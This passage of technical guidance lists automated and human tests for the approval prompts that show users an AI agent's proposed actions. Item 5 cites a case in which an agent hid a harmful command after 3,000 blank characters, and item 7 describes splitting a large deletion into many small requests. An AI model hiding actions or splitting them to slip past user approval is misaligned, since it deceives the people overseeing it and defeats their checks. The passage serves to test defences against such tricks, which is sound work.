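Software can run most of the tests for a specification and its renderings:

1. **Change one fact.** Change each required fact in a sample action and check that the prompt changes too. Ten facts and three renderings, such as an English card, a French card and speech, make 30 comparisons.
2. **Change the agent's explanation.** Everything outside the labelled explanation should stay exactly the same.
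3. **Disconnect a source.** The system should refuse the action or state what is missing, as the specification requires.
4. **Add an unexpected argument.** The system should refuse a call with an argument that the specification does not cover.
5. **Use awkward values.** Try a hundred recipients, two contacts with the same name, and the largest text size on the smallest screen. In a sample from Kodathala and colleagues, the agent hid a harmful command after 3,000 blank characters.
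6. **Change something after approval.** Replace the attachment, add a recipient, or restore the run to an earlier state. The system should run nothing that the user did not approve, and nothing twice.
7. **Split the action.** Send 24 requests to delete 100 records each, and check that later prompts show the earlier deletions.
8. **Let the request expire.** Nothing should run, and the user should learn this from a message such as "This request expired. Nothing was deleted."

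Testing whether the prompt is understandable requires human participants. A developer can show the prompt to people who have not seen the record, then ask them to fill in a blank copy of the record from memory. If one user in five misses a particular fact, a test with ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one who misses it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The developer can then change the wording or layout and run the automated tests again.
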